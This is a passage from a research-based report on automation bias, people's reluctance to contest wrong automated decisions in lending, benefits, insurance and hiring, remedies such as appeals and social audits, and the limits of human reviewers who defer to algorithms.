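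Reading comments by experts changed some of the workers' views about AI. Each worker rated eight comments, which were mostly favourable to AI, mostly unfavourable to it, or about fashion. Days later, workers who had read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion group to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who had read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. Even sceptics became more favourable to AI after reading favourable comments, although neither kind of comment had much effect on views about parole.

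The most persuasive favourable comments were about the technology itself. About 26% of those who read them found the point that AI is accurate most convincing, while only 7% chose the one contrasting it with tired or emotional humans. Human failings mattered much more in the experiments on biased evaluators, where participants chose who would judge them.

Margalit and Raviv's result suggests that experience may not correct misplaced trust, but their study didn't test this directly. The workers learned what the algorithm had decided about them but couldn't check whether it was right. Their experience was more like being refused a loan than solving the puzzles with feedback. Such an experience seems to teach people little about whether AI makes good decisions, so someone who overtrusts a benefit agency's software may go on doing so after a lender's software turns her down. The surveys also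 asked about support for AI in policy, which is related to trusting a system's output but isn't the same thing.

The expert comments shifted people's views of AI in whichever direction the experts leaned. They were about AI in general, so people didn't learn how often any particular system is wrong. Such comments can therefore mislead people as well as correct them, and a vendor could use favourable ones to sell software that doesn't work.

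Warnings about particular answers seem more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial similar to the Pakistani one. In it, 72 doctors trained to use AI assessed six cases with ChatGPT's help, and three of its recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The ratings came from three other AI models, so they would be little help with a mistake that all the models shared.

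### What researchers have yet to connect

General trust in AI is the only attitude that any of these experiments compared with how individuals handled wrong answers. None measured people's distrust of institutions, acceptance of hierarchy (power distance) or financial difficulties alongside how often they followed wrong outputs. The surveys and interviews that asked about these factors recorded what people said they would accept or what they remembered doing. It would therefore be a guess to say that a person who prefers software to a corrupt official will also follow the software's mistakes.

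The guess could be wrong in either direction. The stallholder might choose the software because she distrusts the manager, then check all its output because the same bank runs it. If she is short of money, she has more reason to be careful because a mistake would hurt her more, but she may also have less time to check and fewer people to ask.

Time pressure alone doesn't seem to make people follow more wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 75% for those with no time limit. But a time limit on a puzzle is very different from worry about money, so this result may not apply to economic precarity.

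The results from Pakistan, India and Nigeria don't show that people there are more likely to over-rely on AI than people elsewhere, because none of the studies gave the same task to a comparison group in another country. If doctors diagnosing written cases in Pakistan over-rely on AI more than students solving puzzles in a laboratory elsewhere, the difference could come from their occupation or the task rather than their nationality.

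Researchers could fill part of this gap by adding a short questionnaire to experiments they already plan to run. Before the task, participants would say how much they trust courts, banks and officials, whether they think people should obey their superiors, and whether they could cover an unexpected bill. The main obstacle is sample size. The trial in Pakistan had 44 participants, but a study needs about 190 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.1.

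Gratitude and fear would be harder to study this way, because laboratory participants have no reason to feel grateful to the chatbot or afraid to reject its answer.

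## Why few people contest automated decisions, and how to make contesting easier

If the stallholder accepts a wrong refusal, her lender may never learn of the mistake, because its accounts show which borrowers defaulted but not which rejected applicants it should have lent to. Lenders, benefit agencies and employers therefore discover many of their errors only when someone complains, and the people who most need the money may be the least likely to complain.

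### From a wrong decision to a corrected one

To get a mistaken automated decision corrected, a person has to learn about the decision, suspect that it is wrong and believe she can challenge it. She then has to file the challenge, see the process through and win.

Suppose two benefit offices each make 500 wrong decisions. The first deals mostly with people who have savings and know their rights, while the second deals mostly with people who depend on every payment.

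| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 500 |
| People who notice | 400 (80%) | 250 (50%) |
| People who file an appeal | 200 (50% of those who notice) | 25 (10%) |
| People who complete it | 160 (80% of those who file) | 20 (80%) |
| People who win | 112 (70% of those who finish) | 14 (70%) |

The number of errors corrected is

*E* × *n* × *f* × *c* × *w*,

where *E* is the number of wrong decisions and the other letters are the shares of people who notice, file, complete and win. For the second office, that is 500 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 14.

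Both offices made the same number of mistakes, but the first received 200 appeals and the second received 25. A minister who treated appeals as a count of errors might conclude that the second office's system was eight times better, even though that office left 486 of its mistakes uncorrected. The success rate wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it is 56% at both offices.

Because the shares are multiplied together, the lowest one usually offers the most room for improvement. The second office would correct 20 errors if it decided every completed appeal correctly, and about 22 if 80% of people noticed its mistakes, but 70 if half of those who noticed filed an appeal.

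Two obstacles could explain that 10% filing rate. Perhaps 40% of the people who notice a mistake believe they can challenge it, and only a quarter of those do. If so, a publicity campaign that convinced everyone of their right to appeal would raise the filing rate to 25% at most, unless it also changed whatever stops the other three-quarters from filing.

### Where people drop out

Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, interviewed people in India and the United States about challenging housing decisions. Near Chennai, they spoke to 20 applicants from the Irula community, an Indigenous group with high rates of poverty and landlessness, who needed a free land deed before they could build a house. They also spoke to nine officials and people who helped with applications. Around Boston, they interviewed 15 people, including applicants for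 public housing, case managers, lawyers and housing staff. Officials made these decisions without algorithms, but governments are developing algorithms for similar ones.

Some people never learned there was a decision to challenge. One woman in the Boston area checked on her housing application regularly for about a decade before discovering that her name was no longer on the waiting list. Staff told her to reapply. The housing authorities sent letters by certified mail and generally gave people 10 days to respond, which is little use to someone who has moved or is living in a shelter. One employee waited a few extra days before sending refusals to shelters, and used Google Translate for people she knew didn't speak English. Other applicants couldn't count on this help, because it was up to individual staff.

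Others know about the decision but don't think the institution made a mistake. The Indian woman who blamed her loan refusal on her own typing had no reason to appeal.

Gratitude can stop people from contesting a decision even when they have good grounds. A woman who had moved to the Boston area from El Salvador didn't want to appeal when a housing authority refused her priority status. "I'm very grateful that I'm here and I'm being allowed to live here," she said. Her case manager helped her to appeal anyway, and she won. Asked whether she would appeal again, she said no, because she didn't want to bother anybody. Ramesh and colleagues' borrowers were grateful to a lender for a particular loan, but she was grateful to a whole country, which could discourage her from challenging almost any official decision.

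People in the Indian villages worried more about how officials would react. Residents of one village said a council leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they hadn't supported him in an election. Many women were also reluctant to meet officials alone. Yet villagers were generally willing to contest decisions as a group, while some of the people in the American study didn't want to contest at all. Karusala and colleagues suggest that immigrants hoping for opportunity in a new country see the risks differently from communities with a long history of losing their land. The Indian applicants also already had an organization helping them, which may matter. It arranged many of the interviews and supplied a translator, so the study probably missed villagers who had given up alone.

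Mistrust of the reviewing body discourages people at the same point. Near Chennai, officials often demanded bribes just to acknowledge an application. The problem is milder on online platforms. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West in which 245 people chose not to appeal when a platform removed their content, some because they didn't know how and others because they didn't expect a reply. Another 230 appealed but had difficulty with the process.

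Human review can be a problem for people who prefer software to a corrupt official. The stallholder likes the lending software because it keeps the branch manager out of the decision. If her appeal goes to that same manager, the decision returns to the person she wanted to keep out of it.

People who file a challenge may still lose because they don't use the right words. A Boston lawyer described tenants facing eviction from public housing who tell a hearing that they are sorry and it won't happen again. A lawyer would explain, for example, that the tenant is in treatment for anxiety and depression and that her doctor will review her medication. Another lawyer said that agencies aren't supposed to require "magic language" such as "reasonable accommodation", the legal term for adjusting a rule for a disabled person, but that applicants who don't use it may not get help.

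### How often people appeal health insurance decisions

American health insurers publish unusually detailed figures on refusals and appeals. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones, so they indicate how people respond to refusals in general.

*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, covers plans that people buy for themselves through the government site HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans within Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Patients in these plans need the insurer's approval before getting certain kinds of care.

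| | HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What insurers refused | About 85 million bills from providers in the plan's network | 4.1 million requests for care, in full or in part |
| Refusals that people appealed | Under 1% | 11.5% |
| Appeals that changed the decision | About 34% | 80.7% |

The first column probably overstates how many people put up with mistakes. Those refusals concern bills for care that patients had already received, and a quarter of the recorded reasons were administrative, such as missing information or a duplicate bill, which nobody needs to appeal. Still, insurers recorded only about three appeals per 1,000 refusals, and a third of the appeals succeeded.

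The Medicare figures are more worrying because they cover care that a doctor or other provider had requested and the patient hadn't yet received. Appeals changed about 380,000 refusals, while about 3.6 million went unchallenged. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the 80.7% success rate for appeals may not apply to the rest. But if even 10.5% of the unchallenged refusals would have been changed on appeal, that is about 380,000 more. Some successful appeals may have supplied a document missing from the original request, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer misjudged the evidence it had.

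Appeal rates are a poor guide to where the mistakes are. In traditional, government-run Medicare, people appealed 19.6% of refusals of non-emergency ambulance transport in 2022, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. They appealed only 1.5% of refusals of certain medical equipment, such as artificial limbs and special mattresses, but 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. An official who looked only at appeal rates would investigate the ambulance refusals and might overlook the equipment refusals.

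Many patients don't know they can appeal to someone other than their insurer. In a 2023 survey by KFF, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure and 9% thought they had no such right. Among people with plans like those sold on HealthCare.gov, only 34% knew of this right. People who lose an appeal to their insurer can often go to an outside reviewer, but only about 4% did so in 2024. By then the insurer has refused them twice, and the second refusal may have convinced them that the first was right.

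### Whether a right to appeal changes people's minds

A right to appeal can make a system more attractive even to people who never use it. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between pairs of hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what protections they offered.

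| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, with AI involved | 27.2 |
| A rejected applicant can ask a human to look again | 15.6 |
| An applicant can choose a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
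| An independent body checks the system for bias | 6.8 |

People valued an appeal about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30%. If they wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it much more at the higher rate, because they would be three times as likely to need it. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance that a change of up to 5 percentage points would be negligible, and their results ruled out a change of more than 3.

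Perhaps people value being heard whether or not it changes the result. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research by Lind and others in which people thought a decision fairer if they had a say, even when they had it too late to affect the outcome. But the job seekers may also have suspected that a company with a bad system would handle appeals badly too, so appeals would be less reliable where people needed them more. They were told only that a human would look again, not how often this changed anything.

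Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found a similar benefit with a loan refusal. They told 267 people that a bank had turned down Kim's application for a home or holiday loan, and varied whether Kim could contest the decision. Participants thought the process was fairer if Kim could, mostly because they thought mistakes could then be corrected. Having a human oversee the original decision made no difference.

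They were less impressed by how much say an appeal gave Kim, and tended to think Kim had little say even with one. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's opportunity to express a view at −1.84 without an appeal. The rating rose to −0.81 if Kim could contest the decision and to −0.65 if Kim could contest who or what had made it.

However, Vaccaro and co-authors tested several appeal designs and found that none made people think a system fairer, according to Yurrita and colleagues. The British participants in Dong and colleagues' welfare study were also no more in favour of the AI when they knew claimants could appeal to a public servant. Wang's job seekers may have responded differently because they compared systems side by side, which makes a missing appeal option easy to notice.

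None of these experiments recorded whether anyone filed an appeal, and people who like having the option may not use it. The job seekers could add an appeal to their preferred system without giving anything up, whereas a real appeal takes time and may annoy an employer. Applying for a job also seems to be weak evidence that someone approves of AI hiring, since about 8% of the job seekers doubted that it was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it.

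If an appeal makes people think better of a system without correcting its errors, a deployer can gain acceptance that the system hasn't earned. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets conditions that would make this harder. Reviewers should be impartial and have full access to the record, the provider shouldn't decide which cases reviewers can hear, and people should get an answer by a fixed deadline. A successful appeal should lead to a visible remedy. Without these conditions, according to the paper, people learn that the process is only for show.

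A better test would follow real refusals. An agency could randomly send half of refused applicants its usual letter and the other half a new one, then count how many in each group filed an appeal, completed it and won. Experts would also need to review a random sample of refusals from both groups, including those nobody appealed. Without that review, the agency could mistake a rise in hopeless appeals for success.

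### Making it easier and safer to object

The claimant who received a wrong demand for $1,600 did not object because her expected gain of $480 was less than the $600 total she put on the effort ($300) and her fear of retaliation ($300). Changes to the appeal process could lead her to object even if she is no braver. If someone else does half the paperwork, the total falls to $450 and she objects. She also objects if protection from retaliation lowers the risk she sees from 5% to 2%, or if a rule change raises her chance of winning from 30% to 50%.

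#### A notice she can use

People can't contest a decision they don't know about, so the notice should arrive by a route they use and in a language they read. It should name any automated system involved, list the facts it relied on, and give the deadline and first step for contesting the decision.

Many explanations of AI decisions serve a purpose other than helping people contest them. A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have changed the result, for example that the lender would have approved the loan if the stallholder earned 3,000 rupees more a month. That may help her apply again, but it is based on the assumption that the refusal was right. If the software recorded her income wrongly, seeing the figure it used would help her more. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand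 that a decision be revoked. The paper notes that the model's uncertainty about a case doesn't explain the result, but knowing about it can help a person argue against the decision.

American insurers could have explained their refusals better. In the HealthCare.gov data for 2024, "other" was the most common reason for refusing a bill, at 36%. According to California Insider, since January 2026 insurers have had to give a specific reason when they refuse to approve care in advance, and they must publish their rates of refusal, appeal and reversal every year.

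A good notice is rarely enough by itself. The Boston housing authorities' refusal letters explained the right to appeal and listed legal services, but many people didn't follow up. The woman from El Salvador had a case manager who understood why the authority had refused her, and she won her appeal without ever understanding the reason herself.

#### Payments that continue during the review

Someone who loses a $500 monthly payment and faces a three-month review has to find $1,500 before she learns the result. If the agency keeps paying until it decides, she can afford to wait. For a disputed debt, the equivalent is to stop collecting until the review is over. This would help the Indian borrower whose 15-day loan falls due before her lender has to answer a complaint.

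Paying benefits during an appeal gives people a reason to appeal hopeless cases. It can also deter honest claimants, who may owe the agency $1,500 if they lose. Fast reviews would reduce both problems, and the agency could agree to reclaim the money only from claimants who lied.

#### Protection from retaliation

A promise not to punish people who complain is hard to believe when it comes from the office they are complaining about. A stronger rule would require the deployer to justify any unfavourable decision it makes about someone in, say, the six months after they appeal. The deployer should also keep records of appeals out of the data its software uses.

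Software has an advantage over officials here because an inspector can test whether a past appeal affects the score, by running the same application with and without a record of the appeal. She can't use this test to find out whether a council leader treats people differently because they voted against him.

#### Helpers who can act for others

In Karusala and colleagues' interviews, helpers made a difference at almost every step. Near Chennai, coordinators from the Irula community went door to door to find out which documents each family lacked. They also went with people to meetings and followed up on applications every week or two, so families didn't lose a day's pay each time. In Boston, case managers asked a client's trusted friend or relative to explain what the client might gain by appealing.

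Letting people such as social counsellors file on someone's behalf would spare that person the effort and some of the embarrassment. Because counsellors see many cases, they may also spot an error that each client had assumed was her own fault. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design a tool for understanding and challenging a system that detects welfare fraud. Designing for counsellors makes sense because they can learn how the system works once and use that knowledge for every client.

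But good helpers are scarce. The Boston lawyers mostly worked to keep people in their existing homes, and fewer could help with refused applications. Clients may also need protection from unscrupulous helpers, who could charge for a free appeal or accept a settlement the client didn't want.

#### Complaints by groups

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to a discussion paper on AI and found that respondents saw contestation mainly as a way to protect individuals. But software can make the same mistake about thousands of people, and each of them may think they are the only one affected.

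A group can prove a pattern that one person can't, and its members are harder to punish. Near Chennai, a district official had repeatedly refused widows' benefits to women whose husbands had disappeared, because the women had no death certificates. The women protested together at the official's office. According to the lawyer who worked with the community, the protest attracted the media and the official issued their benefit cards at once. Karusala and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether such exceptions become policy, so women in the next district may have to protest too. A formal group complaint can avoid this if the result applies to everyone whose case contains the same error, even those who didn't join.

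#### A duty to prove the case

Robodebt required people to find old payslips to disprove a debt. Requiring the agency to prove the debt instead would have saved them effort and improved their chances of a successful challenge. Such a rule also addresses the imbalance that makes automated decisions hard to contest, since the organization using the software has the data and knows how the software works.

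The drawback is that an agency will drop some valid claims because it can't find the evidence. That seems acceptable when a wrong decision could leave someone without food or rent, but less obviously so when a platform removes an advertisement.

#### Review without a request

Finally, an agency can have someone check unfavourable decisions before they take effect. People who are too grateful, ashamed or frightened to appeal then also get a review. At the second benefit office in the illustration, a reviewer who checked every decision and caught only one error in five would correct 100 mistakes, compared with 14 through appeals.

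The reviewer would also have to read all the correct decisions, which costs money, and might approve whatever the software suggests. An agency with few staff could start with the decisions that would do the most harm if wrong, such as stopping a person's only income.

### Public hearings and open records in India

Indian activists have combined several of these ideas. In an interview with the AI Now Institute before the 2026 AI summit in India, Nikhil Dey described the work of Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan (MKSS), an organization of workers and peasants he helped found. It began with villagers who weren't receiving the minimum wage on public works. Officials told them the records showed they hadn't done enough work, and that the records were secret.

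The villagers demanded to see the records. When they got them, they held public hearings, called *jan sunwai*, where someone read the records aloud in front of the officials and everyone else concerned. People who had never been to school could listen and respond. The records listed buildings that didn't exist and payments to dead people. These hearings later became known as social audits and gained recognition in law.

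MKSS also helped win India's Right to Information Act of 2005. Dey says officials who fail to provide information must personally pay a fine for each day of delay, which gives them a reason to answer. The coordinators near Chennai used the law to find out where a land application had stalled. They also kept copies of applications and asked officials to sign and date them at each meeting, so nobody could claim not to have received one.

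A recent case in Rajasthan shows how the method might work for automated decisions. Dey says that two million people there had their pensions stopped because they couldn't prove to a biometric system that they were alive, and that people in such cases often don't know why the money has stopped. A pensioner would struggle to contest this alone. But if someone obtained the list of stopped pensions and read it out in the village, the people on it could stand up to show they were alive, and an official would find it hard to insist otherwise. Neighbours would also notice errors that the pensioners had missed.

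Gig workers have made the same argument about apps. Platforms pay them by the job, so they can't check their pay or social security contributions without data on each job. When companies replied that the data was private, a union leader who drove for Uber asked why his own data was being kept from him to protect his privacy. Dey says that Indian gig workers have since won access to data through the law, and he considers this more powerful than a particular wage because it lets them see what the algorithm does. However, he describes only what workers could do with the data, and gives no figures for how many have used it to correct their pay.

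He gives a campaigner's account but acknowledges the dangers. He says more than a hundred people in India have been killed while seeking information under the law. Making records public may protect people as a group while putting the person who asks for them at great risk.

Public hearings also wouldn't suit every decision. Villagers can tell whether a neighbour is alive or a building exists, but not whether a credit score is accurate. Many of the borrowers in Ramesh and colleagues' study had chosen loan apps so that nobody would know about their debts, and reading out their files would humiliate them much as the worst lenders did. For loans, it would be safer to give the records to a trusted organization that could look for patterns and publish its findings without names.

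### Rights to an explanation and a review

European Union law now gives people several rights to question automated decisions, but nearly all of them help only if the person uses them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law allows it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

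The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap, because a deployer can argue that an employee made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision about a contract even where a human could have made it.

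Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't explicitly include a right to an explanation, as Yurrita and colleagues noted in 2023. But in February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet, that people can demand a clear account of the procedure and principles a company applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula isn't enough. The GDPR also lets people authorize a non-profit organization to complain for them, which could help those who are afraid to complain or don't know how.

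Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a human makes with the help of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. If such a decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't give them a right to have the decision reviewed.

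Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone the main rules for these high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 isn't among the rules they want to postpone, but it covers only systems that those rules classify as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether people can rely on it before then.

New York City's law on hiring software offers even less to the individual. It requires employers to have the software checked for bias and to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but, as Wang and colleagues point out, employers don't have to provide one. In their experiment, the bias check was the protection that job seekers valued least.

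The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for couriers, drivers and others who get their work through an app. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and if the worker asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks. The directive also bans retaliation against workers who complain, lets representatives act for them, and requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact each other. A courier who thinks she made a mistake can use it to ask other couriers whether the app has treated them the same way.

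EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a government missed that date, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on the GDPR and her country's existing law.

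## Human oversight when those affected stay silent and reviewers defer

Many people never appeal, so a deployer also has to find the mistakes that nobody reports. The usual answer is human oversight, in which an employee approves or overrides the software's recommendations.

Reviewers have more difficulty catching the software's mistakes when the people affected stay silent. Someone who appeals usually gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the software, such as a missing payslip or a wrong date of birth. If the person affected says nothing, the reviewer may have only the data the software used, and has to notice the mistake alone.

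### What a reviewer risks by disagreeing

Suppose the software recommends refusing a benefit claim, and the officer reviewing it thinks there is a 70% chance the claimant qualifies. If she approves the claim, there is a 30% chance she has paid someone who doesn't qualify. Auditors find half of such payments, so her risk of blame is 15%. If she refuses, there is a 70% chance she has turned away someone who does qualify, but only 5% of those people appeal and win. Her risk of blame is 3.5%, so she is safer refusing a claim she thinks is probably valid.

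If 25% of wrongly refused claimants appealed and won, refusing would carry a 17.5% risk and approving would be safer. Claimants' silence therefore gives reviewers a reason to defer to the software even if they don't particularly trust it.

Legal scholars have a similar worry about judges. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) quote one of them, Surden, who imagines a judge releasing a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, critics can point out that the judge ignored the score. Following the score looks safer because the judge can cite it as a justification.

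Ozer and his co-authors cite Albright's research on judges' bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect to be blamed less if things go wrong after the algorithm recommended leniency. But court records don't show motives, and some judges may simply have thought the algorithm was right.

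### Whether the public blames officials who overrule an algorithm

Ozer and his co-authors tested whether such fears are justified in two experiments with preregistered hypotheses. In the first, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then caused another drunk-driving accident that killed a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge had decided alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The advisers had recommended either probation, which the judge accepted, or prison, which the judge rejected. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge.

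Participants blamed the judge slightly more when the algorithm had given advice than when the judge decided alone. The increase was 9% of the scale when the judge followed the algorithm and 6% when the judge overruled it, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. If Surden is right, the judge should have received less blame for following the algorithm and more for overruling it. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm.

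The second experiment, with 1,423 people, left out the probation officer. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, and could be due to chance. But when the judge overruled the algorithm, people who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least.

Participants who blamed the judge for following the algorithm often thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement. One said that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view explains about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, though they warn that the estimate isn't very robust.

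The fear of punishment therefore seems exaggerated on average, but it may be realistic where people trust experts. An official in a community that distrusts experts may be able to overrule software without much criticism. This is a guess, since the experiments measured Americans' trust in experts, not in courts or agencies.

The results also don't show how a supervisor would react, and a benefits officer probably worries more about her supervisor than about the public. Public opinion would also do little to reassure the school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that, because he could be liable, he would be unlikely to contradict an AI assessment that a student might be suicidal.

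The experiments covered only one kind of mistake, releasing someone who goes on to do harm. Nobody can know whether a person in prison would have reoffended if released, so the researchers couldn't study blame for jailing someone needlessly. Wrongful refusals of benefits are easier to identify, but someone has to look for them.

### Reviewers who follow the advice they like

Reviewers don't always defer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands on automation bias and on *selective adherence*, which means following an algorithm's advice when it matches one's stereotypes. They found no general automation bias. Members of the public showed selective adherence, but civil servants did not. They tested the civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal, when officials may have been unusually alert to discrimination.

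*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to do timed sums and to decide how much borrowed money to repay. They then trained AI models to predict how well people did on these tasks, using their age, education, income and interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality.

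Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants, and earned more if an applicant they had picked did well. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. The researchers warned the group with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated two applicants two grades apart, they picked the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the AI's advice. The researchers didn't test the models on a separate set of applicants, so the advice may have been better here than it would be in a real office.

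Yet the generic AI changed who the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI didn't reduce bias by nationality.

A reviewer can reject a lot of good advice and still adopt the software's bias. Suppose reviewers choosing between an equally qualified man and woman would pick each half the time, but a biased AI leads them to pick the man 55% of the time. Over 10,000 such choices, 500 fewer women get the job. Over the 12 choices that each professional made, the same bias would change fewer than one on average, so no reviewer could detect it in her own work.

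The professionals' preferences also influenced their choices, about as much with AI as without it. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI, and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions were right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions and giving reviewers data on their performance.

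### Whether requiring a reviewer can do harm

Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Most of these policies depend on people being able to recognize bad outputs, and he finds little evidence that they can. But the promise of a human check makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When it harms someone, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the reviewer.

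Green also objects to policies that offer human review only on request, because they put the burden on the person affected and still let the agency tell the public that review is available.

It matters whether reviewers fail because people are bad at this kind of work or because their employers make it impossible. Green's comments suggest that employers are partly responsible. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. A reviewer with 120 files to review in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, barely enough to read a complicated one.

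Defenders of human oversight can reply that reviewers do better with enough time, information that doesn't come from the software, and the authority to overrule it. Some evidence supports this: Green discusses child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistaken risk scores. He also considers having reviewers make their own decision before they see the output, which requires them to study the file and leaves a record of how often the software changed their minds.

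Human reviewers can also contribute something that software lacks. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concludes in a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. *Better together* links human oversight to several kinds of fairness, including accountability, empathy and freedom from discrimination. A claimant who is ashamed of being in debt may explain herself to a patient official even if she would never fill in an appeal form. These are reasons to want good reviewers, but they don't show that an official with four minutes per file will review cases well.

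A fair test would be to give reviewers some files with known errors before the system goes live. If they catch 30 errors in 100, the agency should have to show that the system would still be acceptable with the other 70 uncorrected. This would suit both sides of the general argument about human ability, because it measures the people who will do the job.

Green proposes something similar, which he calls *institutional oversight*. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

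When a system affects a minority, such as welfare claimants, average public approval can hide that group's objections. An agency could reduce this problem by reporting claimants' answers separately and explaining any decision that goes against their views.

### When people distrust the reviewer

Like an appeal, human oversight can bring back the official someone hoped to avoid. If the stallholder's lender announces that a member of staff checks every result, customers who trust the branch may be reassured, but the stallholder may conclude that the manager is back in charge.

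Existing experiments on human involvement mostly report averages, which can hide opposite reactions among participants. In Yurrita and colleagues' study, for example, human oversight made no difference on average to how fair participants thought a loan decision was. Perhaps none of them cared about oversight, or perhaps it reassured those who trust bank staff and worried those who don't, and the two effects cancelled out.

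No one seems to have tested this directly, but the experiment would be simple. Researchers would first ask people how much they trust local officials, then describe the same benefits software to everyone. A random half would also read that a local official reviews each decision. If adding the official raised trusting people's willingness to accept the system by 0.2 standard deviations and lowered distrustful people's by the same amount, the average effect would be zero in a sample split evenly between the two groups. About 800 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the groups. A third version with a reviewer from outside the area would show whether people object to any human reviewer or only to local officials.

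The stallholder would have some reason to be suspicious, because a manager who can override lending software can use that power to help his cousins as well as to correct the software's mistakes. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had some freedom to depart from the AI, and their own preferences about gender and nationality affected how they used that freedom.

Lenders and agencies can limit this while keeping human review by using reviewers from another office and hiding applicants' names. They can also record the reason for every override and look for patterns, such as a reviewer who approves only applicants from his own village. But hiding names also prevents reviewers from asking applicants to explain odd figures.

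### Checking decisions nobody appealed

An agency can find unreported errors by checking a random sample of the decisions that people didn't appeal. One way to do it is as follows:

1. List the unfavourable decisions from the past few months that nobody appealed, and divide them by affected group, for example by language, region or dependence on the payment.
2. Draw a random sample from each group.
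3. Have someone decide each case afresh, without seeing the software's output or the original decision.
4. Count how often the original decision was wrong in each group.
5. Stop using the system if the error rate passes a limit that the agency set before drawing the sample.

Suppose the agency checks 400 refusals from one group and finds 20 errors, which is 5%. A different random sample would have given a slightly different figure. If *p* is the error rate in the sample and *n* is the number of cases, the 95% margin is about

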